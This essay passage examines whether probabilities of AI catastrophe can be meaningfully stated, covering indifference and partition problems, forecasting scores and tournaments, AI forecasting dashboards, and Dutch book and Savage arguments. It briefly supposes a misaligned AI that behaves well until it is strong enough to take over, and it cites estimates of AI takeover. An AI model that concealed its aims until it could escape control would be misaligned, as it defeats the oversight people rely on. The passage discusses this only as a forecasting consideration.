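*On Having No Clue* explains why this problem is so hard to escape. To defend one way of dividing the possibilities, you have to claim that it produces equally likely pieces, but the principle of indifference was supposed to tell you which possibilities are equally likely.

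The same problem arises with quantities. Suppose you know only that the true risk of AI catastrophe is somewhere between one in a million and certainty. If you spread your confidence evenly over the percentages, your p(doom) is 50%. If you spread it evenly over the powers of ten, so that a risk between one in a million and one in 100,000 is as likely as one between 10% and 100%, your p(doom) is about 7%. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand found a geometrical version. He asked how likely a random line across a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The answer is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on what you assume to be equally likely. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel argues that the main proposed solutions fail.

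In *What are the odds?* (2025), Marco Grossi applies the principle to a real model of AI risk, in which humanity survives if AI hits a technical limit, if people ban dangerous research, if powerful AI has safe goals, or if people can detect and disable AI that doesn't. Grossi starts by giving each safeguard an even chance of working if the ones before it fail. Doom requires all four to fail, so its probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. But some methods of overseeing AI need other AI that is already safe, so they are useless if the attempt to make AI safe has failed. Grossi divides oversight into methods that need safe AI and methods that don't, and gives the two equal weight. Oversight then has only a 25% chance of working, and the probability of doom rises to about 9.4%. A further division, for methods that depend on a research ban, raises it to 10.4%. Grossi learned at each step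 how the safeguards depend on one another, but the size of each increase comes from the decision to treat the new pieces as equal.

Ignorance can also mislead people who never do any arithmetic. titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a giant eruption in the next fifty years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, and says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so the friend's guess is 700 times too high. People who consistently avoid very low probabilities when they don't know much will greatly overestimate rare events, even though their caution sounds modest. The same mistake could inflate someone's p(doom).

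Alexander gives a better answer in a later Astral Codex Ten essay, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He still says that total ignorance would mean 50%, but that nobody is totally ignorant about AI. We know that most technologies don't destroy the world, that the world has lasted a very long time, and that AI is more likely to destroy it than a new way of cracking walnuts is. He weighs such facts informally to reach a 20% chance that AI destroys humanity by 2100. In his earlier reply to Cowen, he put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, with no deadline.

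This makes the 50% problem irrelevant, and it also makes it hard to claim that the evidence doesn't support even a rough credence. If you know that AI is more dangerous than a nutcracker and that most inventions are harmless, you know something about the size of the risk. But there is no method that others could follow to get from Alexander's facts to 20%. The facts would fit 2% about as well, and he says that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about a Mars landing.

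### Outcomes missing from the list

Carpenter and colleagues think there is a problem even before anyone weighs the evidence, because a probability distribution needs a specified set of events and nobody can list the catastrophes that AI might cause. Medicine took over a century to develop the vocabulary, laboratory tests and reporting systems that let doctors count a drug's side effects, and AI has nothing similar. Carpenter and colleagues sort possible AI catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that "God alone knows", and nobody can say how large the last group is. They also warn against what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, which is assuming that the worst event so far is the worst possible.

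The natural reply is that if you have thought of five ways AI could cause extinction, you can add "any other way" as the sixth, which makes the list complete by definition. The mathematics allows this. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that not all probability theorists accept the formulation they rely on, and they mention Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who, like Ramsey, treated probability as personal confidence.

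It is much harder to decide how much probability "something else" should get. Grossi adds it to the four safeguards as a way of surviving that nobody has thought of. If it has an even chance of working, the probability of doom halves from 6.25% to about 3.1%. If "something else" turns out to be four separate ways of surviving, each with an even chance, the probability of doom drops to about 0.39%. Grossi concludes that we can't sensibly give "something else" a number or even a range, and that we probably can't give p(doom) one either, except one that depends on what we assume about the unknown.

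The example doesn't support a conclusion this strong. The drop from 3.1% to 0.39% is another case of the partition problem. If, after careful thought, you put the chance that something unforeseen would save us at 50%, you wouldn't have to change it on learning that there were four such things. You could decide that each was less likely to work than you would otherwise have thought. Grossi shows that the principle of indifference can't give "something else" a probability, but experience might. An engineer could check how often the cause of a past industrial disaster was missing from the list of hazards the company had drawn up. People could dispute this reference class too, but it would provide some evidence.

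History suggests that the unforeseen part is large. Grossi notes that engineers developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and that Bell Laboratories at first saw no use for the laser in the telephone business. Bostrom, who takes existential risk very seriously, has written that forecasters must allow for errors in their own assessments, and that this allowance is often the largest part of the estimate when the risk is small and the consequences enormous. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, but point out that no model can calculate the probability that it is wrong, or what the risk would be in that case, so a forecaster who takes Bostrom's advice has to guess.

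A common definition of doom includes anything that permanently destroys humanity's potential, even if humanity survives. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* argues that no computer program could reliably sort simulated futures by this test, because a program has to stop after some finite time and humanity might always recover later. This makes it difficult to calculate a probability by running simulations, but people can still have a credence, just as they can be fairly sure, without living forever to check, that a lost language will never return.

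### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper have a more general objection. Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* takes it from Popper's book *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper argued that human history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. The argument seems to apply especially well to AI, since whether AI kills us depends on what people discover about how to build and control it.

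Popper said that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only so far as new knowledge could affect them, and that social scientists can still predict what will happen under given conditions. Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked why people who worry about AI can't make conditional predictions too, such as how much it would cost to buy as much computing power as a human brain has if computing kept getting cheaper at the present rate. He also pointed out that economic and technological development depend on new knowledge, and that nobody takes this as a reason to do nothing about climate change. In his view, predicting dangerous AI is harder than predicting the climate of 2100 but isn't a different kind of problem.

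Masrani answers that climate scientists rely on laws and AI forecasters only on trends. The law that explains why carbon dioxide traps heat will still hold in 2100. A trend, such as the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, can stop at any time. A child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet at two will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. Masrani therefore doesn't object to forecasts about comets or volcanoes, which don't depend on what we learn.

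The distinction is useful, but it doesn't separate the two subjects as cleanly as Masrani thinks. The temperature in 2100 also depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit, which depends on inventions nobody has made yet. Climate scientists therefore give a separate forecast for each of several emissions levels. AI forecasters can also make separate forecasts for different conditions, but they have no law for working out what would follow from each one. So Masrani has a good explanation of why AI forecasts are so much less reliable than climate forecasts.

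The claim that nobody can have a credence about the outcome goes further. You can't describe a cure for a disease before someone discovers it, but you can still think that researchers are more likely to find one in fifty years than in five. Someone in 1200 couldn't have had a credence that the internet would arrive in the 1990s, because the idea of the internet didn't exist, but they could have wondered whether there would still be people then. We can likewise understand the question of whether humans will go extinct without knowing any of the discoveries that will decide it.

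Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host a podcast together, declined to give a p(doom) in *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?*, a 2024 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira. Chugg said that any number would be a gut feeling and would "vary so wildly from day to day" that it wouldn't be worth defending, which is a sensible reason for him not to give one. Masrani wouldn't even say whether the chance of human extinction or a return to living like cavemen within a century was above one in a million, but he did put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse.

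Comparisons like these can produce a number. The chance of tossing twenty heads in a row is about one in a million. If Masrani thinks AI doom is less likely than that, Masrani's credence is below one in a million; otherwise it is at least that high. The comparison with the Rapture is also hard to reconcile with Popper's argument. If nobody can predict a future that depends on new knowledge, nobody can be confident that AI will be safe. In 2020 Masrani was more cautious, writing that AI risk deserved time and resources because the case for doing nothing had not survived criticism.

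## Can a track record show whose number to trust?

People trust a surgeon with a good record even if they can't follow the surgeon's reasoning, and a forecaster who can't derive a p(doom) from data or theory could ask for the same trust. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that records have been invaluable for identifying good forecasters of world politics, but they don't think a record can do this for AI extinction. Nobody could score an extinction forecast that came true, so the record has to come from other questions, and the dispute is about whether skill on those questions carries over to extinction.

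### How to score a forecast

A single forecast is hard to judge. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 70% chance and the candidate loses, the forecaster may just have been unlucky. With many forecasts, you can check whether the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. These can be one-off events that don't resemble one another, such as an election, a ceasefire and a bankruptcy.

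A forecaster can be well calibrated and still not be useful, though. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help you decide which days to take an umbrella. Researchers therefore also use scores that reward forecasters for telling the wet days from the dry ones.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event 60% scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, if it happens and (0 − 0.6)², or 0.36, if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The same forecast scores −0.51 if the event happens and −0.92 if it doesn't, and scores closer to zero are better. Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by stating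 the probability they believe. If you believe an event is 70% likely and say so, your expected Brier score is 0.21, compared with 0.30 if you exaggerate to 100%.

The two scores treat rare events very differently. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and almost exactly 1, so the second forecaster does only slightly worse. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −13.8, and anyone who said 0% gets minus infinity, which no later success can offset. If the disaster doesn't happen, both forecasters get nearly perfect scores under either rule.

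### What rounding loses

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* to introduce a test of whether exact numbers contain real information about world politics or only arbitrary detail.

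Friedman and colleagues used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. They rounded each forecast to match a vaguer vocabulary and scored its accuracy again. With only low, medium and high confidence available, for example, forecasts of 70% and 95% both become 83.3%. If the exact numbers had been arbitrary, rounding should not have reduced accuracy, and it might even have improved it by making overconfident people's forecasts less extreme.

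Rounding made the forecasts less accurate. The table shows the average increase in the Brier score, so higher figures mean a greater loss of accuracy. Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers, whom the project selected each year.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 categories (likely or unlikely) | 31% | 562% |
| 3 categories (low, medium or high confidence) | 12% | 236% |
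| 7 equal categories (such as "very unlikely") | 2% | 40% |

The superforecasters' percentages are large partly because their errors were small to begin with and partly because a few questions raise the averages. The median losses were 142%, 55% and 10%. Even so, the result is good evidence against the view that a number for a one-off event can only express a feeling. Forecasters had no formula for most of these questions, yet their exact numbers were more accurate than rounded ones.

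The results are less encouraging for small probabilities, which include many p(doom) estimates. When Friedman and colleagues looked only at forecasts between 0% and 14% and rounded them all to about 7%, superforecasters lost a lot of accuracy. Forecasters as a whole did not reliably lose any, and they became slightly more accurate under the logarithmic score. For the group as a whole, then, an estimate of 2% was not clearly better than the word "remote". The forecasts were also short-term, made an average of 76 days before the question closed. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones.

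### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough attempt to get skilled forecasters to estimate the risk of extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. The organisers wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether short-term accuracy goes with any particular view of long-term risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

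Participants argued over 172 questions in several stages and could earn money for persuading others. Since the organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to see who was right, they rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. It had worked as well as ordinary scoring in some earlier tests, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid policies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works for extinction. The method assumes that people who work harder get closer to the truth, which won't happen if there is little evidence to find. Future forecasters can also do well by staying close to the published medians.

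The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. The organisers reported that "few minds were changed" by months of argument, even among the most active participants.

In April and May 2023 they tried again with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters. This time the question was about existential catastrophe, which included some outcomes short of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives median probabilities of 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics. Much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

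Forecasters with good records also disagree with each other, so the superforecasters' record doesn't settle whose number to trust. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* pointed out that Samotsvety, another group of experienced forecasters, had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. Humans might survive a takeover, so this isn't the same event as extinction. That probably explains some, but not all, of the gap between 25% and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction.

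The same commenter noticed that some superforecasters had apparently answered exactly 0%, and wondered whether they had picked the nearest value on offer. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 10,000 but can only answer in whole percentages has to choose between 0%, which rules catastrophe out, and 1%, which is a hundred times too high. People also round when they don't have to. In the Good Judgment Project's data, 74% of forecasts were multiples of 5%, and 19% were exactly 0% or 100%. Such rounding matters little in a forecast about next month's election, but answering in steps of 5% could change a p(doom) by a factor of a thousand. Friedman and colleagues can't say how much the scale affects people's answers, because the project didn't assign different scales at random.

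### Who was right about the short-term questions

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts with them. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. On average, however, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, and may have been slightly better than predicting no change.

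Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, whereas the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts.

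Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI went on to solve one before the year ended.

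These misses discredit the superforecasters' 0.38% if the figure was low because they expected AI to stay weak for a long time, but a person could also expect very capable AI and still think that people will keep control of it. The most direct test is to compare the extinction estimates of the more and less accurate forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found no real difference, with correlations between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risks all close to zero. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with only 38 questions, luck probably accounts for much of the difference between people's scores, and a real link would be hard to detect. More questions will have answers in 2030, but so far the tournament doesn't show that better forecasters are either more or less worried.

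A good record on AI may not be enough either. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews a well-known set of predictions, *What 2026 Looks Like*. The technical forecasts mostly held up, including those about AI agents and the size of the largest training runs, but most of the political, geopolitical and cultural forecasts failed. People who foresaw how fast AI would improve therefore deserve extra trust about what AI will be able to do, but less about how governments will respond, and whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on both.

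### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no realistic record could reveal whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so if the true risk of extinction were one in a million, G would overstate it 10,000-fold. They calculate that F and G would each have to answer about a hundred million questions for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the same chance of getting the better Brier score.

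The numbers are so large because F's advantage is tiny compared with the effect of luck. F and G give different answers only when the true probability is below 1%, which happens on one question in a hundred, and even then G isn't far off. F's average advantage per question is about 0.000025 points under the logarithmic score and 0.0000003 under the Brier score. Luck typically moves the score on a single question by about 0.3 points. Its effect on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so it takes (0.3 ÷ 0.000025)², or roughly a hundred million questions, just to make luck's effect as small as F's advantage. The same calculation for the Brier score gives about a trillion.

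This assumes that F and G answer different questions. In a tournament they would answer the same ones, and most of the luck would cancel out. On 99 questions in a hundred they give the same forecast and so get the same score. Only the remaining questions can separate them. Under the logarithmic score, F gains about 0.005 points on G, on average, each time one of these unlikely events doesn't happen, and loses about 0.5 points when one does.

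With 10,000 shared questions, about 100 have a true probability below 1%. Most likely none of those 100 events happens, and F ends up ahead about 80% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes roughly 100,000 questions under either the logarithmic score or the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures for the number of questions needed are about a thousand times higher for the logarithmic score and about ten million times higher for the Brier score.

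Even 10,000 questions is far more than the 380 in the Good Judgment Project's data or the 172 in the 2022 tournament. Most of the 10,000 would be wasted, though, because F and G agree on them. If the organisers asked only about events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 questions would be enough for 95%. A simpler check would work for a forecaster who exaggerates more. Suppose the forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters. If that is right, about three should happen, and the chance that none does is only 5% (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times). So if none happens, either the forecaster was wrong or something unlikely occurred. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable". But it would be hard to find hundreds of unrelated disasters, and catching someone who says one in 10,000 when the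 truth is one in a million would take about 30,000 disasters.

They also think the logarithmic score encourages exaggeration. The penalty for putting too low a number on something that happens has no limit, so they say an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range. This isn't quite right, as one of their footnotes implies, because the best report is the average. As with Bates's estimate, the average can be far higher than the risk the forecaster thinks most likely, but it is still an honest credence.

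Their better objection is that skill on some questions may not transfer to others. This is the reference-class problem again, applied to forecasters instead of events. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without giving any evidence, that aliens would land within a year, you wouldn't believe it. A good record on a thousand questions about rare floods and bank failures could show that a forecaster doesn't exaggerate small risks in general, but not that AI catastrophe is a small risk.

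### Using smaller disasters to check the largest

AI models can answer thousands of questions about rare disasters, which no human would want to do. They have also become good forecasters. In a contest in the summer of 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

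In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a public dashboard on which four leading AI models estimate the chance of various disasters. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The main question is whether AI will cause an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. At the launch, the models' median estimate was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The institute's panel of human experts had recently given lower figures for a similar question, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

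The models' estimates differ from each other, much as people's do. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) shows estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). The models were also presumably trained on much of what people have written about p(doom), so their estimates aren't independent evidence. The dashboard also includes conditional questions, such as how much the risk would rise if AI improved faster than the models forecast. They estimate that the chance of catastrophe by 2030 would then be 1.42 times as high. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the institute tested AI models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

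The dashboard's forecasts of smaller disasters are more promising. These disasters include human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks, and harm from AI systems that don't do what their developers intended. The models estimate the chance that the total harm passes thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. People can check these forecasts within a few years.

Forecasts of smaller disasters constrain estimates of the largest ones. Anything that kills 10% of humanity also kills more than 100,000 people, so the smaller death toll must be at least as likely to be reached. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2035 has to give at least a 10% chance to an AI disaster that kills more than 100,000 people by then. Many people might find the second claim easier to judge, and change their minds about the first. The constraint is looser for thresholds that count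 money as well as deaths, because a wave of online fraud could cause more than $220 billion in losses without killing anyone.

Smaller disasters can also be evidence about larger ones, but how much depends on how you think a catastrophe would happen. Suppose you put the chance of an eventual catastrophe at 10%. You also think that if a catastrophe is coming, there is a 50% chance of an AI disaster with 100,000 deaths by 2030, and that otherwise the chance is 5%. If 2030 arrives without such a disaster, Bayes's rule lowers your 10% to about 5.5%. If there is one, your estimate rises to about 53%. But suppose you think that a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to take over. You might then put the chance of an early disaster at 5% whether or not a catastrophe was coming, and your estimate would stay at 10% whether or not the disaster happened.

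## Does every decision reveal a hidden probability?

The usual reply to people who decline to state a probability of AI catastrophe is that their decisions already rely on one. Suppose a minister can sign an AI safety bill or leave it unsigned, and both choices have consequences. The minister would presumably sign if AI were as likely as not to kill everyone, and wouldn't if the chance were one in a trillion. Somewhere in between is a level at which the minister's answer changes, so either choice treats the chance as being on one side of that level. On this view, the decision depends on p(doom) whether or not the minister states it. Leaving it unstated only prevents other people from checking the number, and may prevent the minister from noticing that it is absurd.

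### Bets that lose whatever happens

In the 1920s Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently proposed measuring a person's credence by the price they would accept for a bet. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if an AI disaster kills more than 100,000 people by 2030. If John offers $10 for it, he may think the chance is 10%, or he may just be bargaining. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) describes a way to stop the bargaining. John names a price, and Patrick then decides whether John must buy or sell the ticket at that price. If John's credence is 25% and he says $10, he may have to sell for $10 a ticket he thinks is worth $25. If he says $40, he may have to buy it for $40, so his safest answer is $25.

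Ramsey and de Finetti showed that if these prices break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can put together a set of bets, called a Dutch book, on which the person loses whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone has a credence of 0.51 that an event will happen and 0.51 that it won't. They pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it happens and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they get back $1 of the $1.02 they spent and lose 2 cents. If their credences were 0.4 and 0.5, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from them for 90 cents and collect $1. A bookmaker can't make a Dutch book against someone whose credences obey the rules.

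The argument concerns how credences fit together, so it doesn't determine how high they should be. A person who gives AI catastrophe 0.1% and its absence 99.9% is as safe from a sure loss as one who gives them 90% and 10%. The argument also assumes that people will bet, but anyone can avoid a sure loss by refusing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, calls it a very strong assumption that a person must take one side or the other of any bet, and wonders whether any financier has ever felt bound by it. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) identifies another premise, that someone who ought to pay one price for a bet and another price for a second bet ought to pay the sum for both. The buyer in the example could reject this premise, because he can easily see that the two tickets together are worth exactly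 $1.

Another problem with bets on extinction is that nobody could collect if it happened. A pessimist could instead take $100 now and promise to repay $111 in ten years if humanity is still here. Ignoring interest, the pessimist breaks even at a 10% credence in extinction by then (0.9 × $111 is about $100). But the terms a pessimist would accept also depend on how badly they want the money now.

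Some defenders of the argument therefore imagine forced bets, in which a person has to name prices and an opponent chooses the bets. Gamblers can usually decline a bet, but a legislature can't avoid having some policy on AI, even if the policy is to do nothing. Even a forced price may differ from the person's credence. Suppose you have to name a price for a bet that pays $1 if a mathematical statement is true, and you can't prove or disprove the statement. Logic already settles whether it is true, so any price between $0 and $1 exposes you to a sure loss against someone who knows the answer. You might do better to guess and say $0 or $1, although 50% describes your confidence more honestly.

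### What Savage proved

In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the argument from bets to choices of every kind. He described each option by what it would lead to in each possible state of the world. A walk without an umbrella, for example, leads to a pleasant stroll if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. He then proposed seven axioms for a rational person's preferences among such options. The main requirements are these:

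- Given any two options, the person prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them, which is called completeness. The preferences also can't go round in a circle.
- In comparing two options, the person ignores any state in which both lead to the same result. If you would rather bet on horse A than on horse B, you should still prefer A when both bets also pay out if horse C wins. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
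- An outcome is worth the same in whichever state it occurs, and the size of a prize makes no difference to which event a person would rather stake it on.
- No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it overturns a preference. Someone who would not accept any chance of extinction, however small, in return for any benefit breaks this rule.

The other two axioms are that the person prefers something to something else, and a technical condition for cases with infinitely many outcomes.

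Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy all seven of his axioms, there is exactly one set of probabilities that, together with a scale of values, has the person always preferring the option with the higher expected value. This makes the reply to people who refuse to state a probability much stronger, because it no longer depends on their willingness to gamble. If they choose consistently, their choices imply a probability for every state of the world, including those in which AI kills everyone, whether or not they are aware of it. According to Pawitan and Lee, the statistician Dennis Lindley used to demand that critics say which axiom they reject.

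For extinction, an obvious axiom to question is that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Savage worked out which of two events a person thinks more likely by asking which one they would rather stake a prize on. A million dollars is no use if everyone is dead, so even someone who is 99% sure of extinction would rather stake the prize on survival. Pawitan and Lee make a similar point about a person who doesn't care what happens to their money after they die. Savage's system treats every event that would kill this person as one they can ignore, and so gives it a probability of zero.

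Describing the outcome more fully, as "a million dollars with nobody left to spend it", creates another problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, Savage's proof requires preferences over every combination of states and outcomes, however nonsensical. These would include an option that leaves nobody alive in the state in which humanity survives. Looking at how people choose precautions is more sensible, since the loss itself then affects the choice. But the choice depends on both the probability of the loss and its size, and an observer has to separate them.

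### Two votes on AI rules

Suppose a legislature is considering a rule that would cost $1 billion and halve the chance *p* of an AI catastrophe, which would cause a loss of $200 billion. The rule would reduce the expected loss by *p*/2 × $200 billion, or *p* × $100 billion, so it is worth backing only if *p* is more than 1%. A rule with the same effect that costs $10 billion is worth backing only if *p* is more than 10%. A legislator who backs the cheaper rule, but would vote against the more expensive one if it were the only rule on offer, behaves as if *p* is between 1% and 10%.

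The legislator never stated a probability, but we can infer a range for it from the two votes. A vote on a rule that costs 5 units would narrow the range further, because its threshold is 5%. We can also criticise someone who votes for the expensive rule and against the cheap one, even if we know nothing about the risk, because no value of *p* can justify both votes.

But the range depends on the size of the loss. If the legislator values the loss at 2,000 units, each threshold is a tenth of what it was:

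| | *p* needed if the loss is 200 | *p* needed if the loss is 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap rule (cost 1) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expensive rule (cost 10) | 10% | 1% |

The same two votes now imply that *p* is between 0.1% and 1%. A legislator who has a credence of 5% and values the loss at 200 units would vote the same way as one who has a credence of 0.5% and values it at 2,000. The votes show only that *p* multiplied by the loss is between 2 and 20 units. This is a serious limitation for extinction, because people disagree about the size of the loss at least as much as about its probability. Someone who counts all the people who might live in future can value the loss thousands of times higher than someone who counts only those alive today.

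The range also depends on what the legislator thinks the rule would do. If they expect it to reduce the risk by a tenth instead of a half, the thresholds rise to 5% and 50%. If they expect it to halve the risk and also prevent half a unit of ordinary fraud, the threshold for the cheap rule falls to 0.5%. They may also be voting with their party, in which case we can't infer anything about *p* from the vote.

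The same arithmetic applies to people who give a number. Someone who states a p(doom) of 10% but opposes the cheap rule must value the loss at less than 20 units, doubt that the rule would work, or not believe the 10%.

### Acting as if you had a credence

Savage proved that consistent people behave *as if* they had probabilities. Someone who declines to state a probability of AI catastrophe can accept this and still deny having one. A town council that always copies its neighbour's flood defences might spend as if it believed the annual risk of flooding was 2%, even though nobody on the council has ever thought about how likely a flood is. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, observes that nothing in theorems like Savage's indicates that the probabilities constructed from a person's preferences must match the person's degrees of belief. Meacham and Weisberg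 (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that such theorems can neither define degrees of belief nor justify the Bayesian rules for them.

The choices may not even show that the person's degrees of belief are probabilities. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, if we don't assume that the person maximises expected value in the usual way. If we replace each of someone's probabilities with its square, and they take the square root before working out what to do, all their choices stay the same. But their degrees of belief that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails are now 0.25 each, which add up to 0.5 instead of 1.

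Elliott's *Realism and representations in decision theory* asks whether alternatives like this are really different or just different notation, like Fahrenheit and Celsius. In the squared example, the difference seems to be only notation. This answers Zynda's objection to the Bayesian, but it may also weaken the Bayesian's conclusion. If having a credence of 0.5 is only a matter of making certain choices, a refuser can admit to having one without admitting to any feeling of confidence or judgement about the evidence.

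A better reply, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, is that beliefs and desires are the best explanation of consistent choices. This explanation is stronger when there are more choices to explain. Two votes by a legislator could have many other explanations, but if the legislator backs cheap precautions and rejects expensive ones over dozens of votes, and changes sides when new evidence about the danger comes in, it would be strange to insist that they have no idea how likely the danger is.

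### Declining to rank the options

Refusers can also take up Lindley's challenge and reject completeness. Whether this is reasonable depends on what it means to prefer something. Some economists say that a person prefers whatever they choose, which makes everyone's preferences complete, because people always do one thing or another. Most philosophers think of a preference as a judgement that one option is better, and people can lack such a judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. If you had to choose, you could pick one without thinking it better.

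A person can lack a judgement without being indifferent. Suppose a refuser can't say whether the AI rule is worth having at a cost of 5 units. If they were indifferent, they would favour it at 4.9. If they still can't say at 4.9, or even at 4, they weren't indifferent at 5. They might firmly support the rule at a cost of 0.01 and firmly oppose it at 60. With a loss of 200, those two judgements place *p* between 0.01% and 60%, but the person need not favour any one number within that range.

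Savage advised against allowing such gaps, according to Pawitan and Lee. Many philosophers now accept them, provided they can be filled without contradiction. Here, that means at least one value of *p* must fit all the refuser's firm judgements. Someone who meets this condition treats some probabilities as possible and others as ruled out, which is close to having an imprecise credence, a range of probabilities rather than one number.

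### Small worlds

According to Binmore, Savage thought it would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use his theory outside what he called a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the distinction with two proverbs that Savage quoted, "Look before you leap" and "Cross that bridge when you come to it". You can always look before you leap in a small world, because you can work out beforehand how you would respond to anything you might learn, but in a large world you can't work out some of those responses until the situation arises.

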